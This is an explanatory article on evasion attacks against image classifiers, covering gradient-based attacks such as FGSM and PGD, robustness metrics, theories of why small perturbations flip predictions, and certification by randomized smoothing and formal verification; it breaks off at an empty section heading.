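# Evasion attacks on image classifiers and the free tools for testing against them

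## Image classifiers, evasion attacks and free testing tools

An image classifier is a trained model that takes an image and returns a label, usually with a score for each possible label. An evasion attack changes the image so that the classifier mislabels it, without changing the model. Researchers have studied these attacks in earnest since 2013, and anyone can now run them with free software, on either a ready-made example model or their own.

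In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a compact neural network on 60,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard teaching dataset. The network labelled 98.63% of the 10,000 test digits correctly, including a 7 that it identified with a confidence of 0.9986. The researchers then shifted that image's pixels by up to 15% of the range from black to white, in directions computed from the network. The network labelled the altered copy 1, with a confidence of 0.7069. A shift of 15% is probably visible as grey mottling, but it doesn't hide the digit. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used shifts of up to 25% on the same dataset and noted that people read such images without difficulty.

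### What a classifier computes

An MNIST image enters the network as 784 numbers, one for each pixel in a 28-by-28 grid, scaled so that 0 is black and 1 is white. The network combines these numbers with its weights (the values learned in training) over several layers to produce ten scores, one per digit. A final step commonly turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which are the "confidences" above. The label is the digit with the highest score. In symbols, the classifier is a function *f* from *d* pixel values to *C* scores, and the label for an image *x* is the class *c* with the largest *f*(*x*)<sub>*c*</sub>.

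Two more quantities help explain how an attacker finds a harmful change. The first is the loss, a single number that measures how badly the output misses the right answer. Hummel and colleagues trained with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the confidence in the correct label. For the clean 7, the loss was about 0.0014. After the attack, the classifier assigned a confidence of 0.7069 to the label 1, so its confidence in 7 was at most 0.2931 and the loss was at least 1.23.

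The gradient is a list of rates of change. Taken with respect to the image, it has 784 entries, each giving how fast the loss would rise or fall if one pixel became slightly lighter. Training computes a gradient with respect to the weights and adjusts them to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The attack on the 7 did this in a single step, with a formula from Goodfellow and colleagues:

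η = ε · sign(∇<sub>*x*</sub> *J*(θ, *x*, *y*))

Here *J* is the loss, θ the weights, *y* the correct label and η the perturbation (the altered image minus the original). Each pixel value increases or decreases by the same amount ε, depending on the sign of the gradient at that pixel.

### Evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks

The usual reference for terms is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025. It sorts attacks on predictive models by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker wants. Evasion happens at deployment, after training. The attacker alters the input to cause a wrong prediction, which the taxonomy classes as a violation of integrity. The altered input is called an adversarial example.

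Poisoning happens during training. The attacker inserts or alters training data, or tampers with the model's parameters, so that the finished model is faulty. Privacy attacks, like evasion attacks, mostly target a deployed model, but they seek information, such as whether a certain person's record was in the training data or what the model's weights are. Backdoor attacks have features of both poisoning and evasion. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to an input to trigger the wrong label. Vassilev and colleagues classify these attacks as poisoning. A good result in an evasion test is no evidence that the training data were clean.

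*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of classifiers built to resist attack, formally defines a successful attack. A perturbation δ succeeds against an image *x* with correct label *y* if δ belongs to a set Δ of allowed changes and the highest-scoring class for *x* + δ is not *y*. Testers normally choose Δ so that no allowed change alters the correct label. Otherwise, painting over a 7 to turn it into a 1 would count as a successful attack.

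### The choices that define a test

A claim that a model "withstood an evasion attack" is incomplete unless the tester states the attacker's goal, what the attacker knew and which changes were allowed.

In a targeted attack the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, and in an untargeted attack any wrong label will do. The 7 that became a 1 was an untargeted case: the formula only pushes the loss on "7" upwards, and 1 happened to come out on top. Targeted attacks are harder, because with ten classes only one of the nine possible errors counts, so the two success rates don't belong in the same column. (Older security papers use the words differently. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, reserve "targeted" for attacks on particular samples or users, and write "error-specific" for attacks that aim at a chosen label.)

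A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights and gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs. Black-box attacks are score-based if the outputs include scores and decision-based if they contain only the final label. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical and say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a model against the worst case. Biggio and Roli object that no attacker has zero knowledge. Someone who attacks an animal classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and that it was trained on pictures of animals, which is enough to start building a substitute model.

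The allowed changes are usually defined by a norm, which measures the size of a perturbation, and a budget, ε, which is the largest size permitted. Four norms are common, and the same perturbation has a very different size in each. The right-hand column below gives the largest size the attack on the 7 could have reached in each norm if it had shifted all 784 pixels by 0.15.

| Norm | What it measures | Upper limit for the altered 7 |
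|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | Number of pixels changed | 784 |
| ℓ1 | Sum of the changes | 117.6 |
| ℓ2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | 4.2 |
| ℓ∞ | Largest change to any one pixel | 0.15 |

The most common budget in this field is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files commonly store each pixel, or each of the red, green and blue values of a colour pixel, as a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts these values on a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, or 0.031, therefore lets each value move up to eight steps in either direction, about 3% of its range, so a pixel stored as 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The altered 7 had a budget nearly five times as large. The scale also matters when comparing budgets. In a well-known demonstration on a photograph, Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.007, which was one step of the 8-bit encoding after the network's own conversion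 of the pixels.

RobustBench uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small colour photographs, and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. For the CIFAR sets it also has an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which is much tighter overall, since shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of 1.74. But the ℓ2 budget would let an attacker move a single value by half its range, which exceeds the ℓ∞ budget, so a model can pass one test and fail the other. Neither test covers rotations or shifts in colour, and Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations within such budgets necessary but not sufficient.

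### Accuracy with and without an attack

Clean accuracy is the share of images that a model labels correctly when nobody is attacking. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, so testers run an attack and count the images that the model still labels correctly. Images that the attack causes the model to mislabel are certainly vulnerable, but the rest may be vulnerable to a better attack. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a weak attack overstates robust accuracy.

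Many tools report an attack success rate instead. A sensible definition is the share of initially correct images that the attack makes the classifier get wrong, which is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, divided by clean accuracy. Some people divide by all images, so the definition is worth checking. Hummel and colleagues ran the one-step attack and a stronger attack of 20 smaller steps at six budgets, and the success rates below are calculated from their accuracies.

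| ε (ℓ∞) | Accuracy, one step | Accuracy, 20 steps | Success rate, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.63% | 98.63% | – |
| 0.02 | 97.67% | 97.58% | 1.1% |
| 0.05 | 95.03% | 93.90% | 4.8% |
| 0.10 | 84.62% | 75.14% | 23.8% |
| 0.15 | 60.20% | 32.47% | 67.1% |
| 0.20 | 27.89% | 6.02% | 93.9% |
| 0.30 | 1.72% | 0.41% | 99.6% |

At ε = 0.15, a tester who used only the one-step attack would have reported a robust accuracy of 60.20%. The true value is at most 32.47%, so the reported figure would have been at least 27.7 points too high.

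The budget matters just as much. A value of 8/255, about 3% of the pixel range, falls between the rows for 0.02 and 0.05, where this network still gets well over 90% of digits right despite having no special training against attacks. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected the leaderboard results of 98 models trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs. At 8/255 their average robust accuracy is 53.44%, against a clean accuracy of 87.49%, and the most robust of them reaches 75.28% (93.6% clean). The comparison is loose because the leaderboard's attacks are stronger than the 20-step one. The digit network's higher score also doesn't show that it is better defended, since its task is easier and a 3% change is small for an image made almost entirely of black and white.

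For this reason, a robustness curve, which plots accuracy against attack budget, is more informative than any single point on it. Biggio and Roli illustrate this with two hypothetical classifiers, where the one with higher clean accuracy loses its lead as the attack gets stronger.

### From spam filters to photographs

Researchers studied both white-box and black-box evasion attacks on spam filters years before anyone tried them on photographs. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) observed that spammers were adding "non-spam" words to their emails to fool statistical filters. They treated filtering as a game and worked out which changes would flip the filter's classification with the least effort. Their attacker knew everything about the filter, which made the attack white-box. Lowd and Meek dropped that assumption in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam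 Filters*. They found that a spammer with no feedback from the filter could get half of the currently blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer. A spammer who could send test messages to see what the filter blocked needed only 30 words.

In 2013, two groups independently began using gradients to craft evasion attacks. Biggio, Corona and colleagues described one approach in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (dated 2017, when it was later posted online). They altered an image of a 3 until a simple classifier labelled it 7, then turned to malicious PDF files, where the attacker could only add keywords. Adding five to ten was nearly always enough to get past a linear classifier. Neural networks looked far more robust, an early example of a failed attack making a model look strong. Their output was so flat in places that the gradient gave the attack no direction to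 follow. Once the researchers added a term that pulled the search towards typical harmless files, many more attacks on the neural networks succeeded.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change to an image, measured in the ℓ2 norm, that would produce a label of their choice, and made a leading photograph classifier return "ostrich" for a series of images whose alterations were hard to see. In a test on digits, a network kept 51% accuracy under random noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, but computed perturbations about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to 0%. Testing with random noise therefore reveals very little about how well a classifier resists evasion.

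### Free tools and the evidence about them

Free tools now let users run such attacks without deriving anything, and they come in three kinds. A code library supplies attacks as functions that a programmer calls on a model. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes one in which the one-step attack above is a single call with ε as a setting. A self-run test platform is a program that users install on their own machines, and it adds ready-made procedures for choosing a target, launching attacks and recording results. A hosted lab is an online service that runs the attacks for the user, against either an example model or one reachable over the internet.

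All three tools can produce a success rate within minutes, but interpreting it is harder. Theory explains why small changes flip predictions at all, and for some models it can prove that no change within a stated budget will flip the prediction for a given image, though the proof doesn't cover changes outside that budget. Controlled experiments with full access to the model come closest to the worst case, although few outsiders would ever have that access. Experiments that use only a model's answers measure how many queries an outsider's attack needs. Benchmarks run the same attacks at the same budget on many models, which makes the models comparable, but only on a few public datasets.

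A test in a free lab shows that an attack works on the lab's own example model and that a newcomer can carry it out. How well the attack works on another organisation's classifier is unknown until someone tests it there. Audits of the tools address the more basic problem that a faulty attack and a robust model produce the same reassuring number, so the user can't tell from the number alone which one they have.

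None of this shows what real attackers do. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who got images past a commercial phishing detector by cropping, masking and blurring them, without using gradients. Field observation can pick up such cases, but only if someone notices them. Surveys of practitioners can show how many organisations test for evasion, as far as respondents know and are willing to say.

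## Why small changes can flip a prediction, and what can be proved

### Small changes that add up

Classifiers other than neural networks can also be easy to fool. For example, a classifier might tell 7s from 3s by multiplying each of an image's 784 pixels by a weight and adding up the results to get a score. A positive score means 7, and the formula 1/(1 + e<sup>−score</sup>) gives the probability that the image is a 7. Suppose each weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, and a certain 7 gets a score of 2, which is a probability of 0.88.

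An attacker may change each pixel by 0.1. Darkening the pixels with positive weights and lightening the others lowers the score by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 per pixel, or 3.92 over all 784. The score drops to −1.92 and the probability of a 7 to 0.13. (This ignores that a black pixel can't get any darker, which somewhat restricts attacks on real digits.) If the attacker instead lightens or darkens each pixel at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by only √784 × 0.005 = 0.14.

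This is the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues. With *n* pixels, an average weight size of *m* and a budget of ε per pixel, the score can move by ε*mn*, so a change too small to notice at any one pixel can have a large total effect. Training may well produce smaller weights when there are more pixels, so the formula alone doesn't prove that larger images are easier to attack. But with equal-sized weights, an aligned change always moves the score √*n* times as far as a random one. That factor is 28 for these digits, 55 for a CIFAR image and 388 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph. This is why Szegedy and colleagues found heavy random noise much less harmful than a faint computed perturbation.

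When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s, using ε = 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Neural networks aren't linear, but many of their parts are nearly linear because that makes the networks easier to train. One common part, the ReLU, passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. A network built from ReLUs is exactly linear within each of a huge number of small regions of input space.

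Taken literally, the argument requires an image and its adversarial copy to lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that the straight line between them crossed many regions, more than a line in a random direction did. That refutes the literal version, but a looser one could still hold, since a score can keep falling at much the same rate as the line crosses many regions. The attacks by Hummel and colleagues suggest that the rate is only roughly constant. On their digit network, 20 small steps were far more effective than a single step with the same budget. If the gradient had barely changed along the way, the extra steps should have helped little.

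### Room for error in many dimensions

Another argument depends only on the geometry of the data, not on how the classifier works. Suppose that digit images scatter like Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 per pixel, so that a typical image lies 0.3 × 28 = 8.4 from the average one in the ℓ2 norm, and that a classifier gets 1% of these images wrong. A standard theorem about Gaussian distributions (the isoperimetric inequality) implies that, wherever the errors fall, at least half of all images lie within 0.70 of one, which is less than a tenth of the typical distance from the average image.

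Real images, however, don't scatter like Gaussian noise. The theorem also doesn't explain why one perturbation often fools several separately trained models. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such theories often fail to capture what happens in practice.

### Predictive patterns that people don't use

Neither argument explains why training would give weight to hundreds of faint pixel patterns. Ilyas and colleagues argue that it does so because the patterns predict the label. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number. With two classes coded as *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness,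 so a network will pick up useful features that an attacker can easily reverse, which Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features.

In their main experiment, they took the CIFAR-10 training photographs, picked a random class for each one, and perturbed the photograph slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the photograph with that class. To a person, the labels look random. Yet a new network trained only on these photographs reached good accuracy on ordinary test photographs with their correct labels. Since the visible content had no connection to the training labels, the network must have learned patterns in the perturbations that also help classify ordinary photographs.

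In a second experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training set to keep mainly the features used by a network already trained to resist attacks. Ordinary training on this set produced a classifier with good accuracy both with and without an attack. Both experiments gave the same results with other network architectures, which fits the idea that the weakness comes partly from the data. That idea would also explain why attacks transfer between networks, because networks trained on similar data pick up similar non-robust features.

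But this can't be the whole explanation. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher, Preetum Nakkiran, built adversarial examples that don't exploit such features, and that a new network trained on them learns nothing that carries over to real images. It also isn't settled whether people can see the patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes tests with two kinds of adversarial image in which people agreed with the machine's label at rates well above chance.

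### Features in overlapping directions

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues suggested another cause, which lies in how networks store what they learn, and other researchers have since tested the idea further. Each layer of a network turns the image into a list of numbers, and a feature corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of such lists. A layer with 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. The ResNet-18 network, for example, computes 1,000 ImageNet class scores from 512 numbers. With *a*<sub>*i*</sub> for the strength of feature *i* and **v**<sub>*i*</sub> for its direction (scaled to length 1), the reading for feature *j* is

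*a*<sub>*j*</sub> + Σ<sub>*i*≠*j*</sub> *a*<sub>*i*</sub> (**v**<sub>*j*</sub> · **v**<sub>*i*</sub>)

where the sum is interference from the other features. Suppose that 100 features each overlap with feature *j* by 0.1. If an ordinary image activates three of them at strength 1, the interference is 0.3. An attacker who nudges all 100 by just 0.1 produces an interference of 1.0. This is the linear argument again, with features in place of pixels.

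Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition causes vulnerability in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how often the features occur. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where features settled into pairs of opposite directions. Training the toy networks to resist attacks also reduced superposition. Their evidence for a real image classifier, ResNet-18, was only indirect. A tool that decomposes a layer into separate features worked better on versions trained to resist attacks. They say nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a real network, so they couldn't test whether it causes the vulnerability there.

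In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) calculated the most damaging perturbation for a small linear network and compared it with those found by a standard attack. The cosine similarity was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random perturbations scored 0. This match alone proves little, because the best direction in a linear network is simply the gradient. The role of overlap between the feature directions is stronger evidence. In their task, the correct answer is the class with the most evidence in the input. Without overlap, an attacker could change the network's answer only by changing the evidence for the classes concerned, which would tend to change the correct answer too. Overlap lets the attacker use evidence for unrelated classes instead. As separately trained networks came to arrange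 their features alike, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. The researchers also found the predicted structure in larger image classifiers, mostly ones that they had deliberately given a narrow layer.

The overlap and data accounts lead to different predictions for a network with room for every feature. Such a network should be much harder to fool if overlap is the main cause of vulnerability, but it should remain vulnerable if the main cause is non-robust features, since it would still rely on them. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes a way to combine the two accounts, in which training against attacks makes a network drop non-robust features, and storing fewer features reduces overlap. This weakens the ResNet-18 evidence, because reduced overlap could be a side effect of greater robustness rather than its cause. Stevinson and colleagues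 claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary, and the same seems right for non-robust features.

### Proofs that use random noise

None of these explanations gives a safe distance for a particular image, but for the linear classifier of 7s and 3s it is easy to calculate. A budget of ε per pixel lowers the score by at most 784 × 0.05 × ε = 39.2ε, so if the score starts at 2, no budget below 0.051 (about 13/255) can flip the label. Proofs of this kind let testers report certified accuracy, the share of images whose labels are correct and provably can't be flipped within the budget. Robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy measured under an attack.

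For large neural networks, one route to a proof is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, put on a precise footing. It replaces the original classifier *f* with a new one, *g*. To label an image, *g* adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of it, runs *f* on each, and returns the most common label. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the probability of the most common label under this noise and *p*<sub>B</sub> that of the runner-up. Then no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

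R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*<sub>A</sub>) − Φ⁻¹(*p*<sub>B</sub>))

can change the label that *g* returns. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. For σ = 0.5, *p*<sub>A</sub> = 0.99 and *p*<sub>B</sub> = 0.01, the two values are 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652 ≈ 1.16.

The proof assumes the worst classifier *f* that fits these probabilities. Shifting the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the worst *f* has a flat boundary at right angles to that shift. If 99% of the cloud starts on the correct side, the boundary is 2.326 standard deviations from the centre. The correct label keeps its majority until the centre has moved that far, a distance of 2.326 × 0.5 = 1.16. The argument doesn't depend on how *f* works, so *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes the method as applicable to any classifier without modification.

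However, the guarantee covers *g* and not *f*, so an organisation that wants it has to deploy the smoothed version and run the network many times per image. It also has to estimate *p*<sub>A</sub> by sampling. If all of 100 noisy copies get the same label, a tester who accepts a 0.1% risk of error can claim only that *p*<sub>A</sub> is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75 at σ = 0.5. If all of 10,000 copies get the same label, the radius is 1.60. More noise increases the radius for a given *p*<sub>A</sub>, but it also hides the content of the image. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5, using a smoothed classifier with 67% clean accuracy. At a radius of 1.0, they certified 37%, with 57% clean accuracy.

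### Proofs about the network itself

Formal verification analyses a classifier's weights without changing them. The user supplies a network, an image and a budget, and the tool tries to prove that no change within that budget alters the label. A simple method starts with the range of values each pixel can take, calculates the range of every number in the next layer, then repeats this for each layer up to the class scores. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the proof is complete.

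These ranges are often too wide. If two parts of a layer always carry the same value, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always 0, but the simple method gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Better tools track such relationships with linear bounds. If the result is still inconclusive, they split the problem into cases, such as a certain ReLU's input being positive or negative, and bound each case separately. The number of cases can double with every split, so a tool may run out of time before it finds a proof or a successful attack.

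*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports how well the best tools performed in July 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, settled 3,108. These totals are a poor guide to performance on image classifiers, because almost a third of the problems came from a benchmark of tiny sentence classifiers, and others concerned aircraft controllers and power grids. The winner's results on six sets of image problems were more mixed.

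| Images and networks | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two residual networks | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet, one residual network | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10, two small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, three binarised networks | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, six networks trained to be provable | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

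VGG-16 has 138 million weights, so size alone no longer rules out a proof, but some of its 18 problems let the attacker change only a single pixel. The transformers were cut-down models with about 60% clean accuracy, and the perturbation budget was only 1/255. None of the rows estimates robust accuracy, because the organisers of several sets had removed easy images beforehand.

The better evidence for robust accuracy comes from running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of the six networks in the last row, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. The best CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 2/255 had 83.54% clean accuracy and 66.04% certified accuracy, and the tool ran out of time on 6.58% of images. Its true robust accuracy is therefore between 66.04% and 72.62%, a far tighter range than any attack can give. At 8/255, the best certified accuracy was 35.49%, from a network that misclassifies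 43% of unaltered images. The leaderboard models that Bunzel collected average 53.44% accuracy under attack at that budget, but without proof of robustness. Some of that gap may disappear as attacks improve, and the rest would be robustness that current tools can't prove.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers one image, one norm and one budget, though a tester can sometimes convert between norms. Changing each of an image's *n* values by ε gives an ℓ2 size of ε√*n*, so the radius of 1.16 from the smoothing example also rules out any ℓ∞ attack of up to about 5/255 on a CIFAR image, where the usual test is 8/255. On a 224-by-224 photograph, the same radius covers less than 1/255, and the usual test is 4/255. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the two probabilities alone can't justify any guarantee beyond the ℓ2 ball. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based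 Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists variants of smoothing for ℓ0 changes, rotations and shifts, but each needs its own certificate.

Each new image needs its own proof. Certified accuracy on a test set predicts performance on future images only if they resemble the test images, and an organisation's own photographs may not. A proof also guarantees only that small changes to an image will not change its predicted label, which may be wrong to begin with.

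Verification software can have bugs too. One benchmark in the competition contains deliberately hidden counterexamples, and even α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer on it. On the transformer problems, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, while the winner proved 123. Ladner and colleagues warn that this set may not expose false proofs, because its designers had removed most images with known adversarial examples, so the perfect score is somewhat suspect. They also note that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, whereas real networks round their numbers. In borderline cases, the answer can depend on the software and hardware that run the network.

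The largest omission is physical changes, such as moving a camera, dimming a light or putting a sticker on a sign, which can change many pixels by far more than any budget in this section. One set of competition problems involves camera movement, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 cases, but the movements were on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

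## Experiments with full access to the model

Most classifiers in use have no proof of robustness, so testers have to rely on attacks. The most damaging attacks usually follow the model's gradient, which a tester can compute exactly only with the weights. Some search for the most harmful change to an image within a fixed size limit, while others search for the smallest change that causes any error.

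### One step along the gradient

The attack that turned a 7 into a 1 is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. The tester runs the image through the network to compute the loss, then works backwards through the layers to get the gradient at every pixel. The tester then moves each pixel by ε, using the sign of its gradient, and resets any value outside the range 0 to 1 to the nearer limit. *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), a tutorial for the PyTorch programming library, implements this in a few lines of code.

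FGSM ignores the size of the gradient and uses only its sign. For a small change η, the loss rises by about

Σ<sub>*i*</sub> η<sub>*i*</sub> *g*<sub>*i*</sub>

where *g*<sub>*i*</sub> is the gradient at pixel *i*. Suppose three pixels have gradients of 2, −0.1 and 0.5, and ε is 0.1. The best the attacker can do is to change them by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1, which raises the loss by about 0.26. The second pixel hardly matters, but it moves as far as the others because an ℓ∞ budget limits only the largest change, so moving it costs nothing. If the loss were exactly linear, no attack within the budget could beat FGSM.

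### Many small steps

The loss of a neural network isn't linear, so the best direction changes along the way. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues popularised as a robustness test in 2017, recomputes the gradient after every small step:

*x*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = Π(*x*<sub>*t*</sub> + α · sign(∇<sub>*x*</sub> *J*(θ, *x*<sub>*t*</sub>, *y*)))

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection. The projection takes any pixel that is more than ε from its original value, or outside the range from 0 to 1, and moves it to the nearest permitted value. (Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss instead of descending it.)

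With ε = 0.15 and α = 0.01, a pixel that starts at 0.50 moves by 0.01 per step and must stay between 0.35 and 0.65. If its gradient stays positive, it reaches 0.65 after 15 steps. Each further step would take it to 0.66, but the projection returns it to 0.65. If the gradient instead turns negative after the tenth step, the pixel reverses at 0.60 and is back at 0.50 after 20 steps. FGSM would have moved it straight to 0.65, which might not have helped the attacker.

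Testers often start PGD from a random point within the budget instead of from the image itself, since different starting points can lead to different errors. This makes the choice of step size and number of steps more delicate. If the same pixel started at 0.35, 20 upward steps would take it only to 0.55. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) sets the step size so that all the steps together cover 4ε, twice the width of the permitted range. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) describes a step size of ε divided by the number of steps as the general choice, which covers only ε in total. Both are PGD, so a report that gives only the name and the budget omits the step size, which can change the result.

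### The smallest change that works

Szegedy and colleagues were already looking for the smallest harmful change in 2013, and Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published the best-known attack of this kind in 2017. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write the problem as

minimise ‖δ‖<sub>*p*</sub> subject to argmax<sub>*c*</sub> *f*<sub>*c*</sub>(*x* + δ) ≠ *y* and *x* + δ ∈ [0, 1]<sup>*d*</sup>

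The attacker wants the smallest perturbation δ, measured in a chosen norm, that makes some wrong class score highest and keeps every pixel value valid.

For the linear classifier of 7s and 3s, with 784 weights of 0.05 or −0.05 and a score of 2, the smallest change that brings the score to 0 can be calculated by hand. In the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker must shift every pixel by about 0.051. In the ℓ2 norm, the distance is 2/(0.05 × 28) = 1.43. In the ℓ0 norm, the attacker must change at least 40 pixels, each all the way from black to white or white to black.

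Neural networks have no such formula, so attackers search for the smallest perturbation that works. One method Scionis and colleagues use is a modified PGD that changes its budget as it runs. After each success the budget shrinks towards the smallest working perturbation found so far, and after each failure it grows. The distance it finds certainly works, but a smaller one may exist. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of weaknesses in transformer networks, describes the Carlini-Wagner attack as designed to find "the absolute minimum perturbation", but the attack isn't guaranteed to find it.

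These attacks produce a whole robustness curve from one run per image, whereas PGD needs a new run for every budget. Suppose five digits have distances of 0 (already misclassified), 0.03, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.20. Robust accuracy is 80% at a budget of 0.01, 40% at 0.10 and 0% at 0.20 or above.

Using the extra information takes more computing time. FGSM makes its perturbation with one forward and one backward pass through the network, and 20 steps of PGD take 40 passes. Scionis and colleagues allowed each search 1,000 passes. They also combined several searches, keeping the smallest perturbation that any found for each image, and used up to 12,000 passes per image. They compared the resulting curves with those from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on 13 models that they hadn't used to design the combination. Their curves were at least as close as AutoAttack's to the worst case they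 could find on 12 of the models in the ℓ2 norm and on 10 in the ℓ∞ norm. So even a well-regarded attack that uses a lot of computation often misses some harmful changes.

### The Minot State experiment

Hummel and colleagues at Minot State University attacked a very small digit classifier. It has two convolutional layers (which slide small filters across the image), a pooling layer that shrinks the result, a layer of 128 units and an output for each of the ten digits. They trained it for two passes through the training set, in batches of 128 images, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001. They then attacked the 10,000 test digits with FGSM and with PGD, which took 20 steps of 0.01 from a random start.

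Inkawhich's tutorial uses a very similar network with almost the same clean accuracy. The table shows the accuracy of both networks at each budget.

| ε (ℓ∞) | Minot State network, FGSM | Minot State network, PGD | Tutorial network, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.63% | 98.63% | 98.73% |
| 0.02 | 97.67% | 97.58% | – |
| 0.05 | 95.03% | 93.90% | 96.30% |
| 0.10 | 84.62% | 75.14% | 90.59% |
| 0.15 | 60.20% | 32.47% | 77.93% |
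| 0.20 | 27.89% | 6.02% | 55.79% |
| 0.25 | – | – | 32.54% |
| 0.30 | 1.72% | 0.41% | 16.54% |

The two networks' accuracy differs by a tenth of a percentage point on unaltered digits, but by almost 18 points under the same attack at ε = 0.15 and almost 28 at ε = 0.20. One visible difference is that only the tutorial's network includes dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, but differences in training could matter as much. Inkawhich didn't run PGD, so it's unclear how much of the gap would remain under a stronger attack. Accuracy on unaltered digits didn't predict robustness here, and one network's result was a poor predictor of the other's, even though the networks are nearly identical.

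At the smallest budget, FGSM and PGD do equally well against the Minot State network, as expected if the loss is nearly linear close to the image. The gap between them is widest at a budget of 0.15 and then closes because there is little accuracy left to lose. At 0.30, both attacks push accuracy far below the roughly 10% that random guessing would achieve. The perturbations therefore steer the network towards wrong answers, rather than just making the image too noisy to read, which would leave it guessing.

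Hummel and colleagues repeated the PGD attack at ε = 0.15 from five random starts and got accuracies between 32.36% and 32.54%. The result is repeatable, but the worst case may be lower than 32%. A stricter test would count a digit as correct only if the model classified it correctly under all five attacks, and more steps might also lower the figure. At ε = 0.30, PGD still reduced accuracy more than FGSM did, even though the settings limited PGD. Twenty steps of 0.01 move a pixel by at most 0.20 from its starting point, so many pixels couldn't reach the limit, while FGSM could move them there in one step.

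### Why a defence looked better than it may be

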